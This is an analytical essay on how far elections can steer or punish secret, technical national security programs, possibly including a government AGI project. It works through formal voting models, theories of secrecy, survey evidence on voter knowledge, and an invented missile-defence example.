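# How Much Elections Constrain Specialized National Security Programs

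## How an election could control a secret program

Electoral accountability is the control voters have over officials because they can keep or remove them at elections. People who defend secret security programs in democracies often argue that although the public can't inspect a program, the politicians in charge of it must eventually face the voters. The same argument could be made for a government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all or nearly all cognitive tasks. In such a project, the government would directly command the development of AGI, either through public ownership or through binding contracts with companies. Would voters control the project, and in what sense?

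In October 2026 President Trump put his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force' on AI* (2026), the force will reach out to AI companies and public groups. This is far from a government building AGI itself, but it gives an intelligence chief a central role in AI policy. A month later the Justice Department set up a task force to work with Clayton's, and Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicted that the newly elected Democratic majorities would start investigating the AI companies.

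### What a vote can do

Steering means that an election changes a program's decisions before or while officials make them. For example, a town council plans an incinerator, a candidate who opposes it wins, and the council drops the plan before construction begins. Punishing after the fact means that voters remove officials for a program's visible results. A mayor who leaves snow on the roads all January might lose her seat in May, but that is too late to prevent injuries from falls on the ice.

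Voters can also have different aims, known as sanctioning and selection. Sanctioning is voting to reward or punish past conduct, so that officials behave well in order to win re-election. A family does something similar when it promises its roofer the garage job if the house stays dry. Selection is voting for the candidate likely to act well in future, whatever the incentives. This is closer to how the family picks a babysitter. Payment afterwards will do little good if she turns out to be careless, so the parents try to find someone careful to begin with. Both sanctioning and selection can rest on retrospective voting, in which voters judge incumbents by how things turned out rather than candidates by their plans.

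Secrecy weakens sanctioning because voters can't reward or punish conduct they never see. It also weakens selection, though less obviously. Voters don't need to know what a defence minister decided about a particular satellite if they have picked someone whose judgment they trust, but the best evidence of her judgment is her past decisions. If the most important of those are secret, voters have to rely on her speeches, her party or her handling of another department.

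An election can also influence officials before anyone votes. An official who expects voters to object if they find out about a program may change course in advance, which political scientists call an anticipated reaction. This may be the most realistic way for an election to steer a secret program, because voters don't need to know about the program at the time. The effect depends on how likely the official thinks exposure is, how soon it might come, and whether she will still be running for office by then.

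### Six links between a vote and a decision

Ferejohn (2010), in *Secret Votes and Secret Talk*, argued that nobody can sensibly call a government democratic unless some "chain of responsibility" connects the people to laws and policies. For an election to steer one particular program, that chain needs at least six links:

1. Voters learn of the decision.
2. They understand it well enough to hold a view about it.
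3. They care enough for that view to affect their vote. This is salience, and it is distinct from having an opinion: plenty of people have an opinion about daylight saving time.
4. They can tell which officials are responsible.
5. Some candidate with a chance of winning offers something different.
6. The vote comes before the decision is irreversible.

Aldrich, Gelpi and colleagues (2006), in *Foreign Policy and the Electoral Connection*, gave a shorter list for foreign policy in general. The public must hold coherent attitudes, voters must be able to recall those attitudes at an election, and the major candidates must differ enough to offer a choice. After reviewing more than fifty years of research, they concluded that voters do use their views on foreign policy when events and candidates make it salient and the parties offer distinct platforms. This is encouraging, because an older generation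 of scholars had thought public opinion on foreign affairs was little better than a series of moods. But much of the research they reviewed concerns wars that everyone knew about, particularly how many casualties Americans would tolerate in places like Korea and Vietnam. The three conditions apply only once the public has heard of a policy, and it may not have heard of a secret program.

In an invented case, a defence ministry is developing a missile-defence system called Tern and decides to let its software fire interceptors without an officer's approval. The system goes live in two years, and there is an election in one. Everything else favours the voters: most would dislike the idea if they heard of it, the question is simple enough to explain on a leaflet, the minister signed the order herself, and the opposition would willingly promise to reverse it. But if the ministry keeps the decision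 secret, these conditions make no difference, because the opposition doesn't know there is an order to reverse, journalists don't ask about it, and voters judge the minister on other issues, such as taxes and hospitals.

Suppose an engineer leaks the decision six months before the election, and voters are angry. But the opposition's leaders agreed to the plan after a confidential briefing the year before, so neither big party offers to reverse it. Or suppose the opposition is free to object, but the leak comes only after Tern has gone live, and by the next election a rival country has automated its own missiles in response. Voters can remove the minister, but that won't reverse the rival's automation.

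Even with all six links in place, a voter who hates Tern may like the minister's tax policy, and the voter has only one vote to express both views. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on publicity calls such choices package deals.

If each of the six links in the chain had a 70% chance of holding, given that the ones before it held, all six would hold only about 12% of the time (0.7⁶ ≈ 0.12). The 70% figure is just an illustration. A big enough scandal can also make several links hold at once, because the news coverage that informs voters about a program also makes them care and gives the opposition a reason to take a side.

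Voters need to know less to punish officials for a program after the fact than to steer it beforehand. If Tern shoots down an airliner, they can vote out the officials responsible even if they hadn't known about the software and don't understand it. But the harm has to be visible, voters have to blame people who actually had a part in the decision, and they need someone else to vote for.

### What makes a program specialized

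A specialized national security program is one whose choices are wholly or partly classified and require technical knowledge to judge. *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* (Sagar 2007) cites the political scientist Robert Dahl, who had already observed in 1956 that technical complexity and the spread of secrecy rules were both making people's knowledge of the choices before them more unequal.

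Voters would struggle to judge a technical program even if the government published everything about it. They could read the full specification of Tern's software and still be unable to say how often it would mistake an airliner for a missile. People usually deal with this by listening to experts argue in public. Classification prevents that, because the experts who know the details have promised not to discuss them. It also lets officials claim successes that nobody can check. Sagar cites Alberto Gonzales, who as US attorney general defended warrantless surveillance as extremely helpful against terrorist attacks but said he could give no public examples because the program was highly classified.

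Access to such programs is often also compartmented, so a security clearance isn't enough, and each person sees only the part of the program that her work requires. An engineer on Tern's radar may never hear about the firing rule. *Deep Secrecy* (Pozen, 2010) cites a US commission's description of "black" programs, whose very existence and purpose are classified.

Spending might still reveal a secret program, but governments can also hide that by folding the cost into a larger budget line. Sagar wrote in 2007 that the US government had repeatedly refused to release even the most general information about intelligence spending. William Colby, a former director of central intelligence, told Congress that if the government disclosed a single figure, people would immediately ask what it included and why it had gone up or down, and their questions would soon reach the details of what the agencies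 were doing. He was probably right, but voters would need to ask those questions and learn those details before they could have a say in the spending.

### Deep and shallow secrets

How much an election can control a secret program depends heavily on whether the public knows that there is a secret. Under shallow secrecy, people know that officials are keeping something from them but not what it is. Under deep secrecy, they don't know that a secret exists, so they can't ask about it. Pozen took the distinction from the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele, who drew it in 1988 for private dealings such as contracts, and adapted it for governments. If the ministry announces that it is reviewing how much of its missile defence to automate, and that the findings will be classified, the firing rule is a fairly shallow secret. A candidate can demand an inquiry or promise to publish the findings, and voters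 can support her without knowing what they are. If the ministry doesn't announce the review, candidates can't make it an election issue.

Pozen treats a secret's depth as a matter of degree, which depends on how many people know, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and when they find out. The sorts of people matter separately from the number. In his running example, the CIA plots to assassinate a foreign prime minister. Telling a few Justice Department lawyers barely increases the number of people who know, but their main job is to enforce the law, and they may well try to have the plot called off.

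If the public hears about the assassination immediately after it happens, Pozen would still count the plot as a deep secret, because the disclosure came after the "policy formulation window" had closed. By then, people can punish whoever ordered the assassination, but they can no longer influence the order.

How deep a secret is also depends on how it is described. Pozen gives the example of the atomic bomb. In wartime everyone expected the government to be developing weapons, but hardly anyone could have expected that one. A government AGI project might be similar. The public could know that the project exists and roughly what it costs, without suspecting that officials had decided to let the system do most of its own safety testing. In that case, an election fought over the project would have no bearing on that decision.

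### Whether citizens can consent to secrets

The political theorist Dennis Thompson argued in his 1999 article "Democratic Secrecy" that the conflict over secrecy lies within democracy itself, rather than between democracy and security, as it is often described. Voters need publicity to hold officials to account, but some of the policies they want only work in secret. Officials can't ask voters to approve a particular secret without revealing it. Thompson compared this problem to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which people often take to mean that you can't measure something without disturbing it.

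Citizens can openly approve rules on what kinds of things officials may hide, who makes that decision and when the files come out, without seeing the files. Thompson calls this second-order publicity, and in his view citizens can consent to secrecy only if the decision to keep secrets is itself public. He and Amy Gutmann had set out a similar test in a 1996 book. Under that test, officials may hide the details of a policy, but not the policy itself or the fact that they are hiding something. Citizens must be able to accept or reject the policy beforehand and review the details after officials have carried it out. Sagar applies this to secret prisons. The government would need the public's approval to have them, but wouldn't have to discuss any particular prison.

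This leaves elections some influence, because voters may still control the rules about secrecy even when they can't control a particular secret. *The People’s Right to Know and State Secrecy* (2018) makes the related argument that a legislature determines what the state may withhold by specifying what people are entitled to see. The rules also change between administrations. Pozen notes that in October 2001, within a year of George W. Bush taking office, his attorney general reversed the Justice Department's presumption in favour of disclosing records on request. This doesn't show that any voter in 2000 had disclosure policy in mind.

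Sagar doubts that the test would restrain anyone. The executive itself judges how much harm a disclosure would do, which Sagar compares to asking a suspect to provide the evidence. Officials can also claim that merely confirming a program's existence, or giving reasons for hiding it, would do damage, which prevents public discussion from starting. Even if citizens press hard enough to get reasons, those reasons may be too general to rule anything out.

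Thompson grants that some policies "require obscurity" because even a general announcement would defeat them. He gives no examples, but Pozen gives two: the assassination plot, and health officials who keep quiet about a new virus while they work out how dangerous it is, to avoid starting a panic. Pozen accepts that secrecy can be useful here, but he objects that the officials are also deciding what counts as a good outcome. They may know more than anyone about the virus, but they have no special skill in weighing a panic against people's chance to take precautions, and nobody outside the agency gets a say.

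Thompson also suggests that citizens might well consent to such policies if given the chance. *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* reads this as an appeal to hypothetical consent. Such consent might help to justify a secret morally, but it doesn't make officials accountable to voters, because an election records only the consent that people actually give or refuse. A post on the Blog of the APA (2026) describes a case where officials relied on necessity instead. Polish leaders saw their alliance with the United States as a safeguard against Russia, so they judged that security required them to assist the secret American program of extraordinary rendition, in which US agents moved terrorism suspects between countries outside the normal legal process. Perhaps a majority of Poles would have agreed. But the post argues that people can't hold officials to account without knowing what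 those officials are doing and why.

### Three answers to test

Elections might steer secret programs. If so, some programs should have changed course because a candidate campaigned on them, or because officials feared that one would. Elections might instead only punish bad results, in which case programs should run mostly undisturbed until something visibly goes wrong, and careers should end afterwards. That would be tolerable for mistakes a country can recover from, but a mistake with AGI might not be one of those. Or elections might do neither reliably, because the results also stay hidden, because voters see them but vote on something else, or because elections remove the wrong people.

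## What models of elections predict when voters see only results

Economists and political scientists have built simple mathematical models of elections that bear on these three answers. Most treat the official as the voters' employee, who knows things they don't, has different interests from theirs, and wants to keep her job. Researchers can study secrecy in such a model just by changing what the voters see before they vote.

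### Setting a bar for performance

Ferejohn (1986), in *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, assumed that voters never see what an official does, only her performance, which is her effort multiplied by luck. She learns how lucky the term will be before deciding how hard to work, and she would rather work less. At the end of the term, voters replace her if her performance falls below a standard they set in advance. Ferejohn summed up this way of voting with a Kansas farmer's question, "But what have you done for me lately?" Voters ignore campaign promises because a winner has no reason to keep them.

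In Ferejohn's simplest case, luck is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and each unit of effort lowers the official's satisfaction by one unit. Suppose that keeping her office is worth 0.8 units to her and voters set the bar at 0.4. If her luck is 0.8, she needs an effort of 0.5 to reach the bar, and she does no more than that because extra effort would gain her nothing. If her luck is 0.4, she needs an effort of 1, which is more than the office is worth to her, so she makes no effort and accepts defeat. She gives up whenever her luck is below 0.5. Voters therefore get 0.4 in half of all terms, or 0.2 on average. A stricter bar of 0.6 would lower the average to 0.15, because she would give up three-quarters of the time. A bar of 0.2 would also give them 0.15, because she would reach it more often but do less.

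In this model, voters compare the results they see before an election with a minimum standard. They don't need to see anything else, so the model describes punishment after the fact well. If a program's results stay classified or arrive after the election, voters can't count them. The official then gains no votes by running the program carefully, and she has more electoral reason to work on something whose results voters will see, such as roads.

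Ferejohn also found that voters have more control when the office is more valuable to its holder. They have less control in a two-party system than in one with many small parties, because a major party that loses office can expect to return soon. Gieczewski and Li (2023) later corrected the model, showing that a constant bar for reelection isn't the best one. Voters get more effort from officeholders early on if they make the bar more lenient over time, though they still need to see results.

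In Ferejohn's model, voters lose all control over the official if each judges her by what he personally receives. She needs only a majority, so she can satisfy the voters who ask for least and ignore everyone else. Those she ignores would do better to ask for less, and the undercutting continues until nobody asks for anything. Voters can avoid this if they agree to judge her by how the whole country has done. They could judge a missile-defence system like the invented Tern this way, because it protects everyone in the country if it works. But Tern also brings factories and bases to particular towns, and a voter who judges it by the jobs in his town isn't helping to control whether it works.

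### Choosing the right kind of leader

In Ferejohn's model, politicians are all alike, so voters have no reason to look for a better one. Fearon (1999), in *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*, considered what happens when politicians differ. By election day the past term is over, so a sensible voter will choose whoever seems likely to do better in the next one. If the incumbent fell short of the voter's standard but still seems likely to do better than her challenger, the voter has no reason to carry out his threat to remove her, and she knows this. So in Fearon's view, elections work mainly by selecting good types of politician, and voters have little scope to punish poor performance for its own sake.

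The two aims needn't conflict, however. Aruoba, Drazen and Vlaicu (2018) point out that the relevant difference between politicians may be whether they slack off when nobody is watching. In that case, removing officials who performed badly is also a way of finding better ones.

To elect good leaders, voters need to see something that good and bad leaders do differently, even if it happens outside the program. But the trait that matters most in running a secret program may be how a leader handles a small risk of disaster, and her record elsewhere may not reveal this.

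Even if voters see every disaster, they learn little from a term without one. Suppose a careful leader has a 2% chance per term of a program disaster, a reckless one has a 10% chance, and voters initially think their leader is equally likely to be either. After one term without a disaster, the probability they assign to her being careful rises only to 0.98/(0.98 + 0.90), or 52%. A disaster would lower it to 0.02/(0.02 + 0.10), or 17%, but nine in ten reckless leaders finish a term without one. Voters would need 13 disaster-free terms in a row, over half a century if terms last four years, to be 75% confident that their leader is careful.

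Now suppose a disaster lowers a leader's chance of re-election by 50 percentage points. Recklessness adds 8 points to the risk of disaster, so it lowers her expected chance of re-election by 4 points (0.08 × 50). If recklessness also speeds up the program in ways voters can see and reward, and this raises her chance by 3 points, she still does better to be careful. But if only one disaster in four becomes known before the vote, the expected loss from recklessness falls to 1 point, and the 3-point gain outweighs it.

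| | Every disaster known before the vote | One disaster in four known |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in "careful" after a term with no known disaster | 52% | 50.5% |
| Belief in "careful" after a known disaster | 17% | 17% |
| Terms without a known disaster needed for 75% confidence | 13 | 55 |
| Expected cost of recklessness, in points of re-election chance | 4 | 1 |
| Net effect of recklessness if speed gains 3 points | −1 | +2 |

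With these numbers, a leader benefits from recklessness if voters learn of fewer than three in four disasters in time to hold that leader responsible. This can happen even if officials hide nothing, because a reckless decision may take three terms to go wrong. By then, the leader who made it may have retired, and voters will blame someone else.

The example assumes that the leader cares only about re-election. A leader who also wants to avoid a disaster for its own sake will be careful anyway, so voters have good reason to elect one. But they would have to wait half a century for evidence of which leaders are careful.

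### Visible security and invisible prevention

Citizens can punish ineffective counterterrorism policies at the polls only if they can tell which policies are ineffective. People who want the executive to have wide powers against terrorism often assume that elections will keep those powers in check. As Dragu and Polborn describe the argument, a government will avoid repressive policies that make terrorism worse because citizens can vote against it for using them.

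*Politics and the Suboptimal Provision of Counterterror* (Bueno de Mesquita 2007) models a government that can spend on two kinds of counterterrorism. Some measures are visible to voters and work against one tactic, as passenger screening does against hijacking. Others, such as infiltrating a terrorist group, are invisible to voters but help against any tactic. These general measures are especially useful because terrorists can switch tactics, for example by attacking trains if the government makes aeroplanes safer. But voters can reward only the measures they see, and when the government's priorities differ from theirs, the election pushes it to spend too much on visible measures and too little on general ones.

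In this model, then, the election influences the government, but partly in the wrong direction. A minister in charge of Tern would face a similar temptation, because she can show voters a row of new interceptors but not the months engineers spent looking for errors in the firing software, particularly if the software is classified.

The visible spending may still be useful, and voters reasonably reward it because they have no other evidence that the government is trying. A government that already shared voters' goals wouldn't need elections to motivate it, so selecting such a government is valuable here too.

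But visible spending on safety can also count against an official. In *Preventing Prevention*, Gailmard and Patty (2019) set out to explain why democracies spend too little on preventing natural disasters and climate change, where the costs come first and the benefits arrive gradually. In their model, politicians have private information about their motives. Fully rational voters are certain that incumbents spend less on prevention than would be good for voters, yet they re-elect incumbents at very high rates and would punish one who spent more.

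This can happen because voters may treat a large budget request as evidence about the person who made it. Say the minister requests an unusually large sum for testing Tern's software. She might want it because the tests are badly needed, or because a friend owns the testing company. Voters can't easily tell which, since the most likely outcome is that nothing happens, whether the software is tested well or not at all. If they are suspicious enough, the size of the request is evidence against her. An honest minister can foresee this, so she asks for less. Voters know that they are getting too little testing, but they have no reason to replace her, because her successor would be in the same position.

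Gailmard and Patty's model fits some known patterns in how people vote after disasters, but this doesn't show that suspicion causes them. Voters may also like prevention more than the model implies. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, a forthcoming survey study, reports strong support for prevention policies and for candidates who pursue them. But people can picture a flood and can usually go and see the flood wall. They have much less information about a secret program, so the model's suspicion seems more likely to matter there.

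### Seeing the decision without its result

*The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat 2005) showed that letting voters see more can backfire, even when there is no enemy who could use the information. In its model, an expert makes a decision for an employer. She doesn't know how able she is, and cares only about whether the employer thinks she is able. The employer always benefits from seeing the consequences of her decision, but may do worse by also seeing the decision.

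Prat's numerical example can be retold with an intelligence chief who has to say whether a rival country is preparing an attack. There is a 50% chance that it is. The chief is equally likely to be good or bad at her job. If she is bad, her reading of the evidence is a coin toss. If she is good, she always recognises preparations for an attack, but her reading is still a coin toss when there are none.

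Suppose first that the public learns only whether the chief was right. She protects her reputation best by reporting what her reading suggests, and she is right 5/8 of the time. If the public also learns what she reported, saying "no attack" might ruin her reputation, since only a bad chief could miss a real attack. A false alarm does her no harm, because good chiefs raise them as often as bad ones. So she raises the alarm whatever she believes. She is then right only half the time, and the public learns nothing about her ability, because good and bad chiefs give the same report.

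The argument for hiding decisions applies only when one answer would be much better evidence of ability than the other, because the expert conforms only then. Otherwise, she follows her own assessment even when people are watching, and they can judge her better because they saw the decision.

Prat then considered an employer who may not see the consequences of the expert's decision. Only the fear of failure deters the expert from conforming, so an employer who is less likely to see how a decision turned out is better off seeing less of the decision itself. His example is a health reform whose main provisions are public immediately but whose effects take years to appear. A leak from a secret security program can create the same problem. If an engineer reveals that Tern will fire without an officer's approval, the public knows the decision but doesn't know how often the software would be right.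 The minister may then choose the rule that people expect a competent minister to choose, whatever her own tests show.

Governments have long said that officials need privacy to speak frankly. The US Supreme Court accepted this argument in *US v. Nixon*, the 1974 Watergate case, when it defended the principle that a president may withhold some information. Prat's model gives the argument some support, but mainly for keeping a decision secret until people can see its results. He notes that Sweden, which has the world's oldest freedom of information law, gives citizens no right to information about a public decision until officials have implemented it. Secret security programs often hide the results as well. Prat's expert then has no reason to distort her advice, but concern for her reputation gives her no reason to get it right either, and outsiders can't judge her ability.

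### One vote for everything

In the models so far, voters judge one official on one measure of performance. In real elections, a single vote for a candidate covers many issues. Besley and Coate (2008), in *Issue Unbundling via Citizens' Initiatives*, argue that policy on a particular issue may therefore end up far from what most citizens want. They identify three basic reasons why competition between candidates may fail to correct this, all of which depend on each citizen having only one vote.

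A majority can lose on an issue that few of its members vote on. Suppose everyone knows about Tern's firing rule, and 60% of voters would scrap it. Almost all of them care more about taxes, so only 1% of the electorate would change their vote to get rid of the rule. The 40% who would keep it include people who build the system, and 3% of the electorate would change their vote to protect it. A candidate who promises to scrap the rule gains 1% and loses 3%. Both candidates therefore promise to keep it, and the majority has no candidate who would scrap it. This can happen without secrecy, and more publicity would help only if it made the majority care more about the rule.

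Besley and Coate propose letting citizens put a single issue directly on the ballot. Although a classified program can't go on a ballot, the rules about what a government may classify could, in line with Thompson's second-order publicity. Citizens would have to care enough about those rules to put them to a vote.

### Whether experts should decide instead

If voters reward the wrong things, perhaps they should have less influence over technical decisions. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole made a case for this in *The Politician and the Judge* (2004) by comparing officials who face re-election with officials who don't. Elections help the public remove bad officials and discipline the rest. But they also tempt officials to pander, or do what is popular even when they know it is wrong, because voters won't discover the mistake in time. Maskin and Tirole concluded that unelected officials have the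 advantage when the public knows little about the best course of action, when learning about it is difficult, and when the results of decisions are slow to appear. Technical decisions often meet these conditions, especially when they are secret.

This argument is hard to apply to a secret program for two reasons. First, an official can pander only if voters see what she does, so an entirely secret program already protects her from the temptation. Taking away her elections as well would remove some of the discipline without much benefit. Second, Maskin and Tirole thought that elected politicians, not unelected officials, should make the most important decisions. Deciding when to trust an AGI system with weapons would be both highly technical and about as important as decisions get, so their argument doesn't settle who should decide.

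Robert Dahl had already argued against leaving such decisions to experts in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985). He used the term guardianship for the view, which dates back to Plato, that people with special knowledge should rule. Dahl accepted that experts know far more than voters about how a weapon works. But a decision about which risks to accept also depends on what people value, and experts have no special authority on that. Suppose every engineer on Tern agrees that a faster schedule would finish the system two years earlier and raise the risk of a disaster from 2% to 10%. They can't determine from their training whether two years of earlier protection are worth the extra risk. Someone who fears an attack next year may accept a risk that someone living under the flight path would reject.

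This seems right, and it makes leaving decisions entirely to experts hard to defend. But it doesn't show that elections can constrain specialized national security programs. Dahl himself thought decisions about nuclear weapons had largely escaped democratic control.

Elected politicians could choose an acceptable level of risk and leave experts to find the best way of staying below it. Some countries run monetary policy this way, with the government setting an inflation target and an independent central bank trying to hit it. But anyone can look up the inflation rate every month. If politicians limited the risk of disaster to 2% per term and the experts ran a risk of 10%, the public record might still look clean for decades. Voters would have to rely on someone with access to the program, such as a member of Congress or an inspector, to check the risk.

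### How large the effects are

These models can show that an incentive exists and what behavior it encourages, but not how strong it is. In the worked example, recklessness helped the leader because voters' reward for speed raised the chance of re-election by 3 percentage points. If that reward were only half a point, the leader would do better to be careful, even if three in four disasters stayed hidden. Similarly, Bueno de Mesquita's model implies that a government will overspend on visible measures, but the excess could be trivial or most of the budget.

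Aruoba and colleagues propose measuring the effects of discipline and selection by fitting a model of elections to data on US governors. Governors' records are mostly public, but a similar estimate for a classified program would need data on its decisions and failures, which voters and most researchers don't have.

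## What surveys show voters know and care about

The strength of these incentives depends partly on whether voters notice an official's decisions and weigh them when choosing a candidate. Pollsters have asked Americans for decades what they know about security policy and how much it matters to their vote. Nearly all their questions concern policies that anyone could read about, so voters would probably know less about a secret program.

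### Basic facts

At the height of the Korean War, almost a quarter of Americans said they didn't know whether China had a Communist government. During the Berlin airlift, when Western aircraft supplied a city under Soviet blockade, only 37% knew that East Germany surrounded Berlin. Only 42% knew during the Cold War that the United States belonged to NATO, the military alliance it led. Aldrich and colleagues collected these figures in their review of foreign policy and elections, and they point out that people have gaps in their knowledge of domestic politics too. In 1978, in districts where a House incumbent faced a challenger, 37% of people didn't recognise the challenger's name when interviewers gave it to them.

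These quiz questions are old, and a voter who failed them all could still have a reasonable view on whether to send troops somewhere. But newspapers had published the answers. To judge the firing rule in the Tern example, voters would need to know that the rule exists and roughly how often the software makes a mistake, and newspapers couldn't report either fact unless someone leaked it.

### A vote on trade

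*Determining Trade Policy* (Guisinger 2009) tested more directly whether voters know what their own representatives did on a specialized issue, using a survey of 36,501 potential voters in the 2006 congressional elections. The year before, the Senate had voted on CAFTA, a free-trade agreement with Central American countries. Trade agreements resemble security programs in that they are technical, the executive does most of the work on them, and few people can tell how an agreement affects them.

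*Trade Policy is Back in the News* (Guisinger 2020) reports that only 31% of respondents could correctly identify their senators' position on CAFTA, even though the vote was public, concerned a published text and followed an open debate. Some of those who answered correctly may have guessed. The share was 58% for a vote on Iraq, 44% for immigration, and 53% or 54% for abortion, stem cell research, the minimum wage and capital gains taxes.

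Voters also attached little weight to CAFTA. Those who agreed with a senator about a timetable for leaving Iraq were 30 percentage points more likely to vote for that senator than those who disagreed, compared with 5 points for CAFTA. If these differences are causal, a senator whose position offends an extra 10% of the electorate loses about 3% of the vote when the issue is Iraq and about 0.5% when it is CAFTA. They may not be fully causal, since people who disliked a senator for other reasons may also have disagreed with the senator about the war.

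Guisinger also found that on trade, unlike the other issues, incumbents had more support from uninformed voters who disagreed with them than from informed voters who agreed. Senators therefore had no obvious reason to tell people how they had voted, and some politicians seem to have exploited voters' ignorance of their records. The advocacy group Public Citizen found that more than 40% of the incumbents in Congress who campaigned against free trade had voted for it more often than not, even though their opponents could easily have looked up those votes.

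Tern would be technical, like CAFTA, but it would concern war and people's safety, like Iraq. Voters in 2006 rated terrorism well above trade as an issue, so they might care a good deal about Tern if they heard of it. The CAFTA figures are better evidence that people learn little about technical decisions than that they would hardly mind a dangerous one.

### The case that voters know enough

Aldrich and colleagues argue that quiz questions measure the wrong thing, because forgetting a fact doesn't by itself change anyone's vote. It matters more whether voters can say where they and the candidates stand on a policy, and the public does much better on that measure.

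The public's views on foreign policy are fairly steady. The political scientists Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro found 425 foreign-policy questions that pollsters had asked at least twice between 1935 and 1982. Opinion moved by six percentage points or less over the whole period on 51% of them. Larger shifts usually followed changes abroad.

Voters can also use these views to choose between candidates. In surveys from 1980 and 1984, large majorities could accurately describe their own positions on foreign policy and those of the presidential candidates. Their foreign-policy views affected their votes at least as much as their domestic ones did. The surveys covered defence spending, nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union, so they are about the best evidence there is that an election can depend on security policy. Critics later objected that pollsters had chosen these topics because they were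 prominent at the time. But when Anand and Krosnick tested a wider range of topics in the 2000 election, they also found that foreign-policy attitudes affected how people judged the candidates.

People can worry sensibly about a danger without knowing what the government is doing about it. In May 2001, four months before the September 11 attacks, 64% of Americans called international terrorism a major threat, and in another poll that month only 41% thought President Bush was doing enough to prevent it. Aldrich and colleagues show that the commission that investigated the attacks was wrong to conclude that, in the twenty months before them, no American polling organization had thought terrorism important enough to the public to ask about it in a major national survey.

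This is a strong case that voters know enough to have some say over security, but the questions they answered well were broad. A voter in 1984 who wanted to spend less on defence could express that by choosing Mondale over Reagan. She could not use that vote to tell either man how much testing a particular warhead needed. Similarly, the public in May 2001 could have demanded more effort against terrorism, but it had no way of knowing which part of the effort was failing.

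Other researchers have revisited Guisinger's question of whether voters hold politicians to account for particular votes in Congress, and reached a more hopeful answer. Ansolabehere and Jones conclude that voters do. Their survey covered issues from 2005 and 2006, including CAFTA, and most voters had an opinion on most of them, according to a summary on adambrown.info. *Constituents Hold Reps Accountable* extends the test to 44 bills between 2006 and 2018. Its correlations, experiments and statistical method for separating cause from effect all indicate that people think better of a representative when they believe she voted as they wanted.

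A voter responds to how she believes her representative voted, so if she is wrong, she may reward him for something he didn't do. A journalist or an opponent can correct her about an open vote, but her beliefs about a secret program come mainly from what officials choose to tell her.

Representatives also don't need to please voters on everything. The University of Colorado Boulder (2019) described a study in which agreeing with a little over half of a representative's votes was enough for a constituent to approve of them. Griffin, one of the researchers, said they found plenty of reward for agreement but little evidence of punishment for disagreement. A politician who has reached that level of agreement through votes on taxes and schools can disappoint those voters over a weapons program at little risk.

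### Relying on other people's judgment

Most people form a view of a policy by asking which party supports it or what someone they trust thinks, without studying the policy itself. Political scientists call these signals cues. Using them is reasonable, just as it is reasonable for patients to take a medicine because a doctor recommends it, as most do, without reading the trials. Aldrich and colleagues cite research suggesting that voters who pick good cues can, on average, vote much as they would with full information.

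A cue is useful only if its source knows the facts and is free to discuss them. With Tern, classification rules bar both the engineers and the opposition leaders who attended the briefing from speaking. A retired general can go on television, but he left before the ministry adopted the firing rule. The minister knows the facts and can probably get permission to release some of them, but voters are trying to judge her.

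An opposition politician could still say that something in the briefing worries her. This would tell voters a little, particularly if she rarely says such things. But the minister can reply that the full facts would reassure everyone if they could be published, and voters can decide who is right only by which of the two they already prefer.

Voters use party more than any other cue, but it fails when a politician departs from the party line. *Inferences Made Easy* reports that when senators repeatedly vote against their party, their constituents become much worse at identifying how they voted, and more of them hold false beliefs about it. Those constituents also find it harder to connect their own policy views with their opinion of the senator. This may partly explain why so few people knew about CAFTA. Guisinger describes how the two parties' positions on trade had converged by then and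 each party was divided internally.

The party cue also doesn't help voters when both parties agree. From the 1940s to the 1960s, Republican and Democratic presidential candidates agreed on containing the Soviet Union and argued mostly about how to do it. Even in 1968, at the height of the Vietnam War, voters had only vague impressions of Nixon's and Humphrey's positions on the war and saw little difference between them, so they had little basis for a choice. Many people assumed that the candidate they already liked agreed with them. In 1972, George McGovern promised to bring the troops home within six months. Large majorities saw a difference between him and Nixon, and the war influenced votes more than any other issue.

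A partisan fight over a secret program can help voters control it by giving them a candidate to turn to, but it can also lead many of them to stop believing criticism of their own side. Guisinger found that before 2016, when trade wasn't a very partisan issue, campaign advertisements for and against it could change minds in both parties. In late 2017, she surveyed 1,000 Americans before and after President Trump's trip to China. By then, his supporters responded strongly to what he said about trade, but not to evidence that he had broken his promise of more protection against Chinese imports. When the parties agree on a policy, voters will listen to many sources but have no candidate to turn to.

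Leaders can also influence which part of an issue people think about. Aldrich and colleagues cite an experiment in which American support for freer trade varied by up to 19 percentage points, depending on whether the question stressed the benefits or the drawbacks. The effect was more than twice as large among people who had never attended college. In an open debate, opponents can answer with their own description. But if only the government can describe Tern, it can present the program as protection against missiles and leave out the firing rule.

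### Having an opinion and voting on it

People can easily tell a pollster that an issue is important even if it matters little to their vote. When the 2006 survey asked a subsample of 1,000 people how important trade would be in deciding their vote, about half said it was very important (33%) or extremely important (16%). But when the full sample of 36,501 people was asked to name the most important problem facing the country, only one person gave an answer specifically about trade. Agreeing with a senator about CAFTA also made only a small difference to a respondent's chance of voting for that senator.

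Depending on the measure, trade in 2006 was important to half of all voters, to almost nobody, or to a few at the margin. All three results are correct, but they measure different things. The first question let people call every issue important. The second allowed only one answer, so an issue that was everybody's second concern would have scored zero. The third measure is the most useful to a politician deciding whether she can safely ignore an issue, because it comes closest to counting the votes she would lose.

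### AI in the 2026 midterms

The same measurement problem affects the first American election in which AI was a prominent issue. In November 2026, an NBC exit poll found that 56% of voters considered AI and data centers a "crucial" or "major" factor in their vote for Congress, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. CNN reported the two answers separately, as 23% and 33%.

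Voters rated government corruption highly, but they rated the cost of living about as highly. CBS News (2026) reported that roughly nine in ten voters called corruption a major factor, and about as many said the same of the cost of living. In the AP Voter Poll, a separate survey of voters in all 50 states, more than half called corruption "crucial", slightly more than said so of the cost of living (Boston 25 News, *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections*, 2026). Voters could name as many issues as they liked as factors, and most evidently chose several.

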